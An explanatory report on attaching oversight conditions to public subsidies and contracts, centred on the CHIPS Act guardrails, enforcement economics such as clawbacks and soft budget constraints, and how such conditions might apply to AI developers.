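# Attaching oversight conditions to public AI subsidies and procurement

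## What oversight conditions on public money are

An oversight condition is a limit, test, reporting duty or inspection that a company accepts in return for public support or a public contract. The US Department of Commerce attached one to its November 2024 award to TSMC Arizona, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese company that makes over 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips. The subsidiary can receive up to $6.6 billion in direct funding and $5 billion in loans toward three factories in Phoenix, according to *TSMC Arizona*, a project page of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In return, TSMC and its affiliates may not materially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. The federal rule, eCFR's *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*, requires a company to sign an agreement containing that ban by the day of its award.

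The money comes from the CHIPS Act of 2022, in which Congress set aside $39 billion to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had made final awards to 19 companies for 40 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Governments have since used the same kind of bargain to ask AI companies for security measures, model testing and access for inspectors. The force of such a demand depends first on what the government is giving, because that determines what it can withhold.

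### Forms of support and what the state can withhold

A grant is money, or another thing of value, that the state transfers for a public purpose. The U.S. Code defines a grant agreement as one meant to support or stimulate an activity that a law authorizes. The general federal grant rules, in eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance*, let an agency respond to a breach by withholding payments, disallowing costs, suspending or terminating the award, refusing further funds, or starting proceedings to bar the recipient from federal awards. The Commerce Department pays CHIPS awards in installments, as projects reach construction, production and commercial milestones. An official expected TSMC to receive at least $1 billion by the end of 2024, according to Axios' *Biden administration finalizes $6.6 billion TSMC award* (2024), so the government still held most of the award after signing it.

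A tax credit reduces the tax a company owes. Any company that meets the legal test can claim it without negotiating an award with an agency. Congress set the credit for chip factories at 25 percent of capital costs and raised it to 35 percent in 2025. The government has no installments to stop, so it enforces conditions through recapture, which means taking the credit back through the company's tax bill. The Treasury's final rule, in the Federal Register (2024), provides for recapture if the company materially expands chip manufacturing in a country of concern within ten years. According to the accounting firm EY (2024), the credit then falls to zero unless the company shows that it abandoned the transaction within 45 days of an official notice. The ten years run from the day the property enters service, so a factory that opens in 2028 is subject to the limit until 2038.

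With a loan, the state can refuse to release money the borrower has not yet drawn, and the loan agreement can let the state demand early repayment if the borrower breaches the conditions. A loan guarantee is a promise to pay a private lender if the borrower fails to. The best time for the state to insist on terms is before it signs the guarantee, because afterward the lender is relying on it.

A land lease gives a company the use of a public site while the state keeps ownership. *Regulating via Conditionality* (Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor, 2025), a review of research on conditions in industrial policy, lists land concessions among the usual public incentives, along with grants and tax breaks. The state can refuse the site, decline to renew the lease, or end it early where the lease allows. Scotland obtained large investment commitments from developers by leasing sites through ScotWind, a program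 for offshore wind farms. But Scotland's price caps may have cost the state a great deal of revenue, according to Vishnu Venugopalan, a former practitioner-in-residence at Harvard.

Computing time is access to processors that the state owns or pays for. The state can close the account and cancel unused hours, but it cannot take back a finished training run, so the conditions are hard to enforce once training is done.

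The last instrument is the purchase contract, which is used for procurement. Its principal purpose is to acquire goods or services for the government's own use, according to the statutory definition reproduced in *Grants/Contracts Differences* from OSTI, the Energy Department's information office. The government can withhold the sale, and the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman describes two ways of doing so in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). An agency can exclude bidders who do not meet a condition, or give a better score to those who do. Once a contract is running, the government can also terminate it "for convenience", without proving a breach.

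### How a condition differs from a regulation

A condition on public money binds only those who take the money, whereas a regulation applies to everyone it covers. For example, a chip maker that never applied for a CHIPS award or claimed the tax credit has made no promise about China, although export controls, which are regulations, still apply to it. A company that breaks a condition mainly risks losing the benefit, while one that breaks a regulation risks a penalty even if it never received any benefit.

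Governments are free to set these conditions because recipients consent to them. In *Agency for Int'l Development v. Alliance for Open Society Int'l, Inc.* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the general principle that a party who objects to limits on federal funds can decline the funds. But the Court also held that Congress violated the First Amendment by requiring groups that took money to fight HIV/AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the requirement extended beyond the funded program to the groups' own speech. The CHIPS expansion limit also extends beyond the funded program, to factories on another continent, but it restricts investment rather than speech. Conditions on what an AI model may output are closer to the First Amendment limit.

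The agreement behind a condition can also protect the company. A final CHIPS award is a binding contract that the government cannot undo without cause, and Axios reported in 2024 that this would keep TSMC's award safe even if the new Congress repealed the act. The same contract contains the company's promises. Relying on a contract also has drawbacks for the public. Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that agreements between an agency and a single vendor lack the open deliberation and durability of a statute, and that the parties can amend or narrow them. Her concern is military AI, where the stakes of a quiet amendment are unusually high, but the legal point applies to any negotiated award.

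The two tools can be hard to tell apart in practice. The Department of Energy's 2026 contract clause on "unbiased" AI also applies to subcontractors at every tier, so a model developer may have to meet federal terms without signing a federal contract. The developer could in principle refuse the business, but it has less freedom to do so if most of its large customers sell to the government.

### Timing, legal source and coding

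Some conditions must be met before the state pays. The CHIPS statute (U.S. Code, *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America*) requires an applicant to have already made commitments on worker training and to have a plan for dealing with security risks in its supply chain. Other conditions apply after payment, so TSMC could spend its whole award, open all three factories and still have to repay the money because of a transaction in the ninth year.

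In *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023) distinguish ex-ante from ex-post conditions. They treat a rule that only small firms may apply as an eligibility test rather than a condition, since nobody expects a firm to shrink to qualify. They also exclude the activity a subsidy directly pays for, such as exporting under an export subsidy. On this definition, staying out of advanced production in China is a condition of the CHIPS award, but building factories in Arizona is not, because the award pays for it.

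Conditions also differ in who wrote them. Congress wrote the expansion limit into the statute, and the law firm Orrick reads it as requiring Commerce to recover the full award after a breach (*CHIPS Act What Companies Need to Know*, 2022). Under a neighboring provision (U.S. Code, 2021), the Secretary "shall" recover the full award from a company that knowingly enters certain joint research with a foreign entity of concern, while the general grant rules use "may". The law also bars recipients from spending award money on buybacks, but TSMC negotiated a wider promise with Commerce not to buy back its own shares for five years, with exceptions in the award agreement. Commerce and TSMC could change that promise between themselves, whereas only Congress can remove the expansion limit from the statute.

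Bulfone and colleagues also distinguish between hard-coded and soft-coded conditions, terms they borrow from programming. A hard-coded condition names a specific behavior that an official can check directly, such as a number of jobs or a share of local parts. A soft-coded condition changes how a company is governed, how it works with others or what it must disclose, without fixing a particular result. Their examples include public shareholdings, independent directors on the board and continuing duties to share information. Under the European Union's Chips Act, for instance, the Commission can ask subsidized factories about their production capacity after certifying a supply crisis. Nobody knows in advance what the crisis will be or what information the Commission will want.

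Bulfone and colleagues present this as a continuum. In AI testing, a duty to pass a named security test before a model's release would be near the hard end. A duty to give government evaluators access to future models, for tests that nobody has designed yet, would be near the soft end. They think soft-coded conditions are harder to enforce and often more contentious, but better suited to fields where the benchmarks are still unknown. Advanced AI is such a field, so the drafter has to choose between a term that officials can check and one that will still be relevant in three years.

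### The Mazzucato and Rodrik taxonomy

In a 2023 working paper that became a journal article in 2026, Mazzucato and Rodrik sort conditions along four dimensions and apply them to cases from energy, medicine, chips and regional aid. The last column below applies their questions to the CHIPS program. The program includes a profit-sharing term, "upside sharing", under which recipients owe the government part of any returns far above their own projections.

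| Dimension | What it asks | In the CHIPS program |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior targeted | Does the state want affordable access to the product, a change in the firm's direction, a share of profits, or reinvestment? | Expansion limit (direction); upside sharing (profits); buyback limits (reinvestment) |
| Fixed or negotiable | Do the same terms apply to all, or does each firm bargain? | Expansion limit for every recipient; milestones set award by award |
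| Risks and rewards | Who pays if the project fails, and who gains if it does well? | Public money covers part of the investment; the state shares in unusually high returns |
| Measurement | Can anyone verify compliance, and who does so? | Milestones, with regular financial and program reports |

An agency can set a fixed condition without a statute by announcing one term for all applicants in its funding notice, and it can drop that term from the next notice without asking Congress. The taxonomy also has no separate category for security or safety, which have to fit under "direction". The taxonomy is descriptive, and Mazzucato and Rodrik do not try to measure whether the conditions in their cases changed firms' behavior.

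### How a condition ends

A condition can simply run its term. It can also end early, in four ways.

Congress can end an oversight condition by repealing the law behind it. In 2025 it repealed much of the clean-energy support in the Inflation Reduction Act, as Luuk Schmitz of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies notes in *Industrial Policy Conditionality*. A firm that can no longer claim a credit has no reason to meet the wage and sourcing standards that came with it. Repeal is public and takes a majority in both chambers.

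An amendment changes the terms the parties agreed to. In August 2025 the government converted federal awards to the chip maker Intel into a 9.9 percent stake in the company, without a vote in Congress. Intel reported that it no longer had to meet the project milestones in its original contract.

A waiver excuses one recipient, project or agency from a rule that still applies to the rest. Waivers let a program continue when a rule doesn't suit a particular case, but someone has to judge each request. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* describes a Pentagon AI strategy that relies on broad waiver authority while retirements, buyouts and staff cuts reduce the number of officials who would exercise it.

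A condition can end without any change to its text if the agency doesn't enforce it. The general grant rules allow this, since an agency "may" act on a breach but doesn't have to. Even mandatory wording can leave some discretion. The tax credit's recapture rule applies to a "significant transaction" as determined by the Treasury Secretary, so nothing happens if the Secretary makes no determination. Non-enforcement is the hardest way for a condition to end to detect from outside, because it doesn't have to produce a document. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no CHIPS award that Commerce had publicly rescinded or reduced, which is consistent both with every recipient having kept its promises and with Commerce having chosen not to check.

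### Safety aims and other aims

Few of the conditions that governments attach to chip and AI money are meant to promote AI safety. Those that are include duties to submit a model for testing, to protect its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, to report incidents, and to let an outside body inspect or suspend a system. The CHIPS expansion limit serves trade and security policy toward China. The act's training commitments and the requirement to pay construction crews the prevailing local wage serve workers. Other conditions are more narrowly political. The Energy Department treats compliance with the White House's "unbiased AI" principles as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, and its officers can terminate a contract for noncompliance.

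A single document often combines several of these aims. *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026) finds that a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, addressed real gaps, such as weak testing authority, but bundled the fixes with sourcing mandates and politically derived demands on how models perform. A dispute over such a clause can defeat its testing provisions even if nobody objects to testing.

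The aim of a condition that lasted also affects how far one can generalize from it. Schmitz observes that geopolitical conditions often have broader support than social ones, and Bulfone and colleagues attribute the strict China terms in American industrial policy to bipartisan agreement about the Chinese threat. If the expansion limit outlives a change of government, the reason may be its statutory form, or that neither party wants to be seen paying for factories in China. A testing duty could take the same statutory form and still lack that bipartisan support.

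## When a condition changes what a company does

A condition can stay in force for its whole term and still have no effect, because the company may find it cheaper to break its promise than to keep it. A company that has already received public money will comply, on purely financial grounds, if

c ≤ p × e × (R + V)

Here c is the cost of complying, including any profit the company gives up. p is the chance that the government detects a breach, and e is the chance that it then enforces the condition instead of waiving it or letting the matter drop. R is the money the government can recover, and V is the value of the future support the company would lose. The right-hand side is therefore the company's expected loss from breaking the condition.

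### A worked example

Suppose a company has received $1 billion, all of which the government can recover, and expects no further support. The government has a 50% chance of detecting a breach and, if it does, a 20% chance of enforcing the condition. The expected loss from a breach is 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $100 million, so the company complies only if compliance costs less than that.

Ordinary setbacks can reduce e to about 0.2. This happens if an agency opens a recovery case after 60 percent of the breaches it detects, settles or grants a waiver in 40 percent of those cases, and wins 55 percent of the rest.

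Now suppose the government pays half the award and holds back the other half. Refusing a payment is easier than recovering one, because the agency already has the money and the company has to ask for it. If the chance of refusal after a detected breach is 0.8, a company that breaches the condition expects to lose $50 million of the half it has received and $200 million of the half still held back. It will now comply at any cost up to $250 million, even though the size of the award and the chance of detection haven't changed.

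| Terms of the award | Expected loss from a breach | Highest cost at which the company complies |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, paid in full | 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 billion | $100 million |
| Half paid, half held back | 0.5 × 0.2 × $500 million + 0.5 × 0.8 × $500 million | $250 million |
| Paid in full, with $2 billion of future support at stake | 0.5 × 0.2 × $3 billion | $300 million |

Holding money back helps only until the government pays the final installment. After that the limit returns to $100 million, even if the condition has years left to run. Complying may also have become more expensive by then. A company with no plans to build factories in China loses little by promising not to, but the promise could cost it a great deal if Chinese demand doubles. A company is therefore most tempted to break a long condition near the end, when the government has the least left to withhold.

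Some violations are also much easier to detect than others. A new chip factory is hard to hide, but an AI developer that fails to report a worrying test result may leave no evidence outside the company. If the probability of detection, p, is 0.1 rather than 0.5, the $100 million limit drops to $20 million.

### What accepting an award reveals

A company that takes the $1 billion and plans to break the condition expects to lose $100 million and keep $900 million. Even if the government were certain to recover everything, the company would end up roughly where it started, apart from interest and legal fees. When only the award is at stake, honest and dishonest applicants both have reason to sign, so the government can infer little from a signature about whether a company intends to comply.

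A condition would deter dishonest applicants only if their expected loss exceeded the award. With p at 0.5 and e at 0.2, the company would have to stand to lose more than $10 billion, made up of the award plus more than $9 billion in future business or penalties. Few subsidy programs put companies at risk of losses close to that size.

A CHIPS award covers only part of the cost of a factory, so a company that signs one has to put in its own money and is probably serious about building. But a company that is serious about building in Arizona could still intend to expand in China in the ninth year of its award.

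Some companies plan around the threat of having to repay a subsidy. Schmitz reports that firms in a European subsidy program have begun designing projects to stay just below the €50 million threshold at which future clawback rules would apply. Companies can therefore avoid a strict condition before signing an agreement if they can choose a project that falls outside it.

### Evidence from inspections and repeat contracts

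Governments often respond to weak compliance by inspecting more. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this approach with an environmental regulator in India. They doubled the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants, assigning the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. According to the description of the study's replication data, inspectors cited these plants for violations twice as often, but the regulator was no more likely to penalize them.

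In the formula, p rose while p × e stayed about the same. Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting of the random visits rather than a lack of sanctions. An inspection raises the expected loss only if it finds a breach that the regulator is willing to punish.

The prospect of future business had a much larger effect in Italy. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) studies Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water around Rome. Acea's contracts with the firms that maintain its grid had always included penalties, but Acea never enforced them because the courts were too inefficient. In October 2007, its engineers began scoring worksites on 136 safety and quality items without telling contractors what the scores were for. Contractors complied with about 25 percent of the items inspected.

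That December, Acea announced that the scores would count for a quarter of the marks in future auctions, with price making up the rest. Compliance passed 80 percent before the first such auction and later settled around 90 percent. Since the new inspections had started before the announcement, most of the improvement probably came from what contractors stood to lose (V) rather than the chance of being caught (p). Contractors also improved more on the items with the heaviest weights, as one would expect if they were calculating how much each item would affect their scores.

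Andreyanov and colleagues caution that the system suits only buyers who hold many auctions for similar contracts. A government that buys AI services every year fits that description, but one that subsidizes a chip factory once a decade does not, unless the company also wants tax credits, defense contracts or a subsidy for its next factory.

### The soft budget constraint

The value of e, which we have treated as fixed so far, depends on what the government would lose by enforcing the condition. Suppose that recovering $1 billion creates a 50 percent chance that the company will abandon a factory worth $3 billion to the government. The government would gain $1 billion but expect to lose $1.5 billion, so it has good reason to grant a waiver. If the company can work this out, the threat of recovery has little effect on it.

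Economists call the general problem a soft budget constraint. The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea around 1980 to explain why socialist economies had so many inefficient enterprises. Managers knew that the state would cover their losses, so they gave little attention to profit. Economists usually explained the state's willingness to cover losses by politics, such as the fear of unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that the same thing can happen with a lender who cares only about money.

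In their model, a bank funds a project without knowing whether it is good or poor. A good project finishes after one round of funding, while a poor one needs a second round before it returns anything. Suppose each round costs $1 billion and a poor project, once finished, returns $1.4 billion. The project loses $600 million, so the bank would have refused it at the start if it had known. But after spending the first billion, the bank can stop and lose all of it, or spend another billion and get $1.4 billion back. It continues, because that cuts its loss from $1 billion to $600 million. An entrepreneur with a poor project, who gains privately from finishing it, foresees this and applies for the money.

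The bank would do better if it could commit to stopping funding. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that it can't, because both sides would later agree to renegotiate any such promise. They treat a soft budget constraint as the norm and ask what could harden it. Their answer is to divide the money between two lenders. The first bank then has to give the second a share of the proceeds in return for the next round of funding. This gives the first bank less reason to monitor the project, so the finished project is worth less. If that value falls below the cost of the second round, nobody will pay for it, and the threat to stop becomes believable. But good projects that take a long time also lose their funding.

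The model is about unprofitable projects, but its reasoning also applies to broken subsidy conditions. Dewatripont and Maskin observe that even the threat of jail may not be very credible if the entrepreneur is needed to finish the project. A government is also likely to be more lenient than a private lender, because it cares about jobs and chip supply as well as its own money.

Larger awards may therefore do less to deter breaches than they appear to. If the government raises an award from $1 billion to $5 billion and becomes so dependent on the factory that e falls from 0.2 to 0.04, the expected loss from a breach is still $100 million. By analogy with the second bank, it might help if the officials who decide whether to recover the money were not responsible for the factory. On that reasoning, Treasury officials who administer a tax credit should find it easier to enforce a condition than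 Commerce officials who have spent years getting a plant built, although both departments answer to the same president.

That working relationship is part of the problem. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, a survey of the literature, treats close administrative ties between firms and the state as intrinsically related to renegotiation. Officials who work with a company every week know its difficulties in detail and have a stake in its success.

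### How renegotiation lowers the threat

Enforcement often weakens through contract amendments. The Texas Enterprise Fund pays companies to create jobs in the state. Between 2003 and 2013, Texas amended 30 of the fund's awards a total of 36 times, according to a state audit described in The Texas Tribune's *When Firms Missed Job Goals, Perry Relaxed Rules* (2014). The state's policy was to amend a contract only if the company had met its earlier targets or paid penalties. Even so, of 15 companies with amended contracts that filed compliance reports in 2010, eight missed their new targets, according to a separate Texas Tribune article.

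Defenders of these amendments argued, fairly, that nobody can predict a business cycle. A recession can raise the cost of compliance for a company that made its promise in good faith, and if the state then insists on the original terms, it might lose every job at the site. But an outsider can't easily tell such a company from one that promised too much to win the award. In either case, amending the terms gives the next applicant a reason to expect leniency. The same concern applies to the federal government's 2025 amendment of Intel's award, which involved far more money.

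### Amsden's reciprocity principle

Some governments have managed to withdraw support from companies they depended on. The economist Alice Amsden studied how South Korea, Taiwan and other late industrializers did this. In *Industrialization under New WTO Law* (1999), she calls the underlying idea the principle of reciprocity, under which the state ties every subsidy to a performance standard it can monitor. For example, cotton textile firms could sell in a protected home market only if they met export targets.

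Amsden describes the institutions that make this work as a "reciprocal control mechanism", an idea from engineering. Such a mechanism needs ways to detect what firms are doing, judge it against a standard, and change their behavior, and the people responsible for each must communicate. Detection corresponds to p in the formula, and the rest mostly to e. Export targets made detection easy. In *East Asia's Challenge* (The American Prospect, 1990), Amsden calls even modest targets "unambiguous, transparent standards" for measuring performance.

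Thailand's Board of Investment, which granted tax breaks and import protection, sent inspectors to check whether firms had bought the technology and installed the machinery they had promised. Each year it withdrew benefits from an average of 7 percent of its clients for breaking the agreed terms. Since that is a share of all clients, including those that complied, the share of violators that lost their benefits must have been higher.

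South Korea had two further advantages. It had nationalized the banks, so a company that missed its targets risked losing its next cheap loan, which made V very large. And according to Bulfone and colleagues, when firms missed export or local sourcing targets, the government sometimes transferred their assets to competitors. This directly remedies the soft budget constraint, because the company loses the factory but the country keeps it.

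These methods would be hard to copy. Amsden attributes them partly to capable bureaucracies and to business interests too weak to challenge the state. In 1990 she did not rank the United States high among the countries that might adopt the model. Schmitz adds that East Asian performance targets suited industries where the technology was already known. Nobody has a measure of an advanced AI model's safety as simple as an export figure, which is easy to check at the border.

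### The case that conditions erode

A company can also lobby to lower e. In the first example, a company with compliance costs of $80 million obeys because it expects to lose $100 million otherwise. If lobbying halves the chance of enforcement, the expected loss falls to $50 million, and the company saves $30 million by breaking the condition. It could profitably spend up to that amount on lobbying, and more if it could get the condition removed and keep the subsidy.

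The people whom the condition protects have much less reason to act. Suppose it spares 50 million people an average loss of $10. The total benefit is $500 million, several times the cost to the company, but few people will spend an afternoon reading a draft award amendment to save $10. If the condition requires a security test for an AI model, people may not know that it protects them, because the attack that would harm them hasn't happened.

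*The Bait and Switch of Austin's Economic Development* (UT News, 2019) describes how Dropbox, eBay and Facebook dropped out of incentive agreements with the city of Austin while still trying to collect millions of dollars from the Texas Enterprise Fund. The state did not publish its contracts online, and no independent body verified the jobs. The companies could escape the city's stricter terms without any official waiving them, because they could choose which government to deal with.

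Companies don't always fight conditions. Bulfone and colleagues compare India, where industrialists campaigned against the state's attempts to discipline them, with South Korea, where the large conglomerates supported similar institutions. Indian firms had a protected home market and little need to improve, whereas Korean firms depended on state help to compete abroad. This fits the formula, since firms accepted discipline more easily when they had a lot of future support to lose.

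The group that a condition protects can also organize to defend it. Bulfone and colleagues describe unions as an effective counterweight to industry in several countries, including Israel, where the trade union federation owned enterprises that helped the state establish conditions. Unions are natural defenders of a wage condition, but a testing condition would need a defender among security agencies, insurers or the firms that carry out the tests.

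### The case that conditions take root

The opposing argument starts from the fact that companies pay much of the cost of compliance early. Suppose a security condition costs a company $100 million, with $80 million for secure facilities and new systems and $20 million for running them. Once the company has spent the $80 million, abolishing the condition saves it only $20 million. It will keep complying even if e falls from 0.2 to 0.05, because the expected loss would then be $25 million, which is still more than the $20 million running cost.

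The company may even come to defend the condition, because competitors could enter the market without spending the $80 million if the government dropped it. The staff who run the security program, the outside auditors and the suppliers of approved equipment also depend on the program for work. They form a small, well-informed group with a direct interest in keeping the rule, which the dispersed beneficiaries lacked. But they may defend the rule just as firmly after it has stopped being useful.

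This argument is stronger for duties to build things than for prohibitions. A duty to build a testing team or a secure data center leaves the company with something it has paid for, while a promise to stay out of a foreign market leaves much less behind and can cost more to keep each year as that market grows. If sunk investment were the main reason conditions lasted, duties to build things should outlast prohibitions.

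### Evidence that would separate the two

Both arguments can explain why a condition is still in force, so its survival alone is weak evidence for either. Lobbying records are more informative, especially if they distinguish companies that have already paid to comply from those that haven't. If conditions tend to erode, both groups should ask for relief, but if conditions become entrenched, companies that have spent the money should stay quiet or oppose relief for the others. A cluster of waivers just before a costly deadline, followed by few requests once companies have met it, would also favor the argument from sunk investment.

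A fair test also has to compare conditions with the same legal form. A statutory prohibition may outlast a negotiated duty to build a testing team simply because Congress is slower to act than an agency. The best test would compare terms in the same award that the same officials could amend but that required different amounts of upfront spending by the company. Researchers would need the original contract, its amendments and waivers, and a record of each detected breach and how the agency responded.

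Acea's experience partly supports each side. Its contractors had already invested in raising their compliance to around 90 percent, yet they still strongly opposed the scoring rule, which had cut their profits by making them compete harder. New managers dropped the rule in 2011, after 36 auctions, amid doubts about whether European procurement law allowed it. But compliance stayed at around 90 percent for years afterward, which Andreyanov and colleagues attribute partly to lasting changes in equipment and management. Acea had also kept the audits and given its inspectors the power to stop work after a major violation, so the contractors still had a financial reason to comply.

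## The CHIPS Act guardrails on work in countries of concern

The CHIPS Act places two limits, which officials call guardrails, on companies that receive its funding. One restricts new chip-making capacity in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The other restricts joint research and technology licensing with "foreign entities of concern", most of which have ties to those countries. A company that breaks either limit may have to repay its entire award, however small the breach. By January 2025, the limits covered $30.7 billion in awards and $5.5 billion in loans, according to the Congressional Research Service.

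Congress wrote both guardrails into the *Semiconductor incentives* section of the U.S. Code but left the Commerce Department to define many of the terms that determine when they apply. Commerce can therefore change much of what the guardrails cover by revising those definitions.

### The limit on expansion

For ten years after its award, a recipient may not engage in any "significant transaction" involving the "material expansion" of chip manufacturing capacity in any of the four countries. A draft amendment published by Senator Cotton's office would have barred "any transaction" involving "the expansion" of capacity. The words "significant" and "material" in the enacted law allow companies some expansion. Congress left the definition of "significant transaction" to the agreement between Commerce and each recipient, and it did not define "material expansion".

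Commerce defined most of the missing terms in a September 2023 regulation, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*, issued by NIST, the part of Commerce that runs the program. Adding a cleanroom, production line or other physical space to an existing plant counts as a material expansion if it raises the plant's capacity by more than 5 percent. Building a new factory of any size also counts. Capacity is the number of silicon wafers a plant can start processing in a year. Commerce measures growth against a baseline written into the award agreement and adds up everything the company builds over the ten years.

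The two exceptions are for "legacy" chips, which use older technology. Logic chips, which process data, qualify if they are from the 28-nanometer generation or older. Flash memory qualifies if it has fewer than 128 layers. Commerce excludes some chips made with old technology, including radiation-hardened chips and those made from compound materials such as silicon carbide, because it considers them critical to national security.

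The first exception covers existing legacy plants, which can expand by less than 10 percent over the ten years. At 10 percent, Commerce treats the work as a "significant renovation" and the plant loses its exemption. The second exception covers both new and existing legacy plants if at least 85 percent of the plant's output, by value, goes into final products used in the country of concern.

The limit also binds the recipient's affiliated group, a category from tax law that generally means companies linked by at least 80 percent ownership, so a parent company can't accept an award through one wholly owned subsidiary and build in China through another. A joint venture 60 percent owned by the recipient would normally fall outside the group, but the limit would still apply to the recipient's own transactions with the venture.

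### The limit on research and licensing

The second guardrail bars a recipient from knowingly doing joint research or licensing technology with a foreign entity of concern if the work relates to a technology that Commerce has identified as a national security concern. Any company based in one of the four countries is a foreign entity of concern. So is a company elsewhere if the government of one of those countries, or companies and people based there, hold at least 25 percent of its votes, board seats or equity. The definition also covers some individuals. NIST explains that it includes an Iranian national working in Russia but not a Chinese national working lawfully in South Korea.

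The listed technologies include the chips that Commerce considers critical to national security and many of the electronics subject to export controls. The guardrail can prohibit work that an export license permits, so a recipient could comply fully with export law and still lose its award.

This guardrail has a harsher penalty clause than the expansion limit, because the only waiver Congress included in this part of the law is for delayed construction. But the ban covers only technologies that the Secretary has listed, so a later Secretary could weaken it by shortening the list, without waiving any penalty. The ban also has no fixed length, since it lasts for the term of the award, which Commerce sets case by case.

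### From notice to repayment

A recipient must notify Commerce of any planned significant transaction that may materially expand capacity in a country of concern, even if it believes an exception applies. The chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify the notice, which describes the other parties, the chips, and the plant's current and planned capacity. Commerce can also open a review without a notice, for instance after a tip from an outsider.

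Once it accepts a notice, Commerce has 90 days to make an initial decision, and it must consult the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. If Commerce decides against the transaction, the company has 14 days to ask for reconsideration, after which Commerce has 60 days to reach a final decision. If that decision is also against the transaction, the company must abandon it and certify within 45 days that it has done so. These periods add up to 209 days, or about seven months. The process can take longer because the count of days pauses while Commerce is waiting for information and during a government shutdown.

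Commerce can suspend payments as soon as it makes an initial finding of a violation. A company that goes ahead with a prohibited transaction owes the government the full award, plus interest from the date of the final decision. Commerce can refer an unpaid debt to the Justice Department.

For the expansion limit, Commerce and the company can avoid that outcome through a mitigation agreement, which amends the award to require steps that reduce the risk to national security. A company might, for example, agree not to make certain products in the new plant. If the company complies, Commerce can waive some or all of the repayment. The statute provides for mitigation when a company is planning a prohibited transaction, but the regulation also allows it after the company has carried one out. This gives a company some reason to build first and negotiate later, although its whole award would be at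 risk while it negotiated.

Congress also exempted Commerce's decisions on the expansion limit from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A company that wanted to contest a clawback in court would need another ground, such as breach of contract.

### What the industry won in 2023

Commerce published a proposed rule in March 2023 and received 27 comments from chip companies, trade groups, a union, a foreign government and others. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), whose members account for 99 percent of the U.S. industry by revenue, sent line-by-line edits. It argued that companies needed to keep their existing plants in China competitive, and that China accounted for about a third of all chip sales. The table compares its main requests with the results.

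| Term | March proposal | What the association requested | September rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant transaction | $100,000 in total over the term | A much higher figure, counting only related transactions | No figure in the rule |
| Material expansion of an existing plant | More than 5%, including growth from new equipment | More than 10%, excluding upgrades | More than 5%, counting only new cleanrooms, lines or other space |
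| Growth that ends a legacy plant's exemption | 10% | 15%, or a test based on construction | 10%, counting only new cleanrooms, lines or other space |
| Output that must serve the local market | 85%, by final use | 70%, or a test based on where chips are shipped | 85%, by final use |
| Measurement of capacity | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly |
| Ownership that makes a company an affiliate | 50% | 80% | 80% for the expansion limit |
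| Patent licenses | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed |
| Mitigation for research and licensing breaches | None | Same as for expansion | None for the recipient's own breaches |

The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that replacing one machine or upgrading a ventilation system would probably have exceeded the $100,000 threshold. Commerce replaced this public, uniform limit with one negotiated in each award agreement, on the grounds that different applicants might need different thresholds. The change probably matters most for small additions to existing plants, since a new chip factory costs billions of dollars and would exceed any plausible threshold.

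Commerce refused to raise the 5 percent limit on growth, but the new wording helped the industry more than the table might suggest. A company might replace old machines with faster ones and raise a plant's capacity by 12 percent without adding a production line or floor space. That could have been a material expansion under the proposal, but it is not one under the final text. Companies that had asked for a 10 percent limit therefore got no numerical limit on this kind of growth. A careful company might still ask Commerce before upgrading, because the economic analysis accompanying the final rule describes upgrades as permitted "if overall production capacity is not increased".

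NIST had a reasonable argument for the change. Output fluctuates with demand, whereas a cleanroom stays the same size and officials can easily tell when a company has built another. Commerce therefore gave up control over some growth in exchange for a test easier to enforce. Export controls still restrict which machines a company can install.

The two sides disagreed most clearly about the 85 percent test. Chip makers sell to device manufacturers and distributors, so they often don't know where the final products end up. The Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that companies would leave a margin for error, making the threshold 90 percent or more in practice. It proposed using the place of shipment instead. But a chip shipped to a factory in China may leave the country inside a phone, and NIST wanted to avoid subsidizing companies that add to a glut of cheap chips on world markets.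 NIST told companies to build better tracking systems. Given that aim, Commerce was right to reject the shipment test, though the choice of 85 percent over, say, 75 is harder to defend, since its main precedent was a definition in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial regulation.

Companies obtained exceptions to the research and licensing restrictions for patents, technical standards, customer support and work within their own corporate group. They could also continue projects already under way if the award agreement listed them. Commerce refused to exempt published basic research or collaboration between chip equipment makers and their suppliers, because either could help a country of concern advance its technology.

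The statute's wording settled several of these disputes, sometimes in the industry's favor. Commerce proposed a 50 percent ownership test for affiliates but dropped it because the law already contained an 80 percent test for the expansion limit. When companies asked for a mitigation process for research and licensing breaches, Commerce replied that the law required it to recover the full award.

Companies also pointed out that the law's research and licensing ban covers only the recipient, not its affiliates. Commerce agreed, but it worried that a parent company could have a subsidiary take the money while the parent did the prohibited research. It therefore used its general power over award terms to add a separate condition covering any company under common control with the recipient. If one of these companies breaches the condition, Commerce can recover all or part of the award or negotiate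 a mitigation agreement. The negotiated condition covers more companies than the statutory ban but gives officials more freedom to be lenient.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), called the new expansion standard "narrower, but still wide-ranging" and the technology standard "amorphous". The second criticism has some basis, because Commerce declined to define when research "relates to" a listed technology, though it said that needing an export license is one sign that it does.

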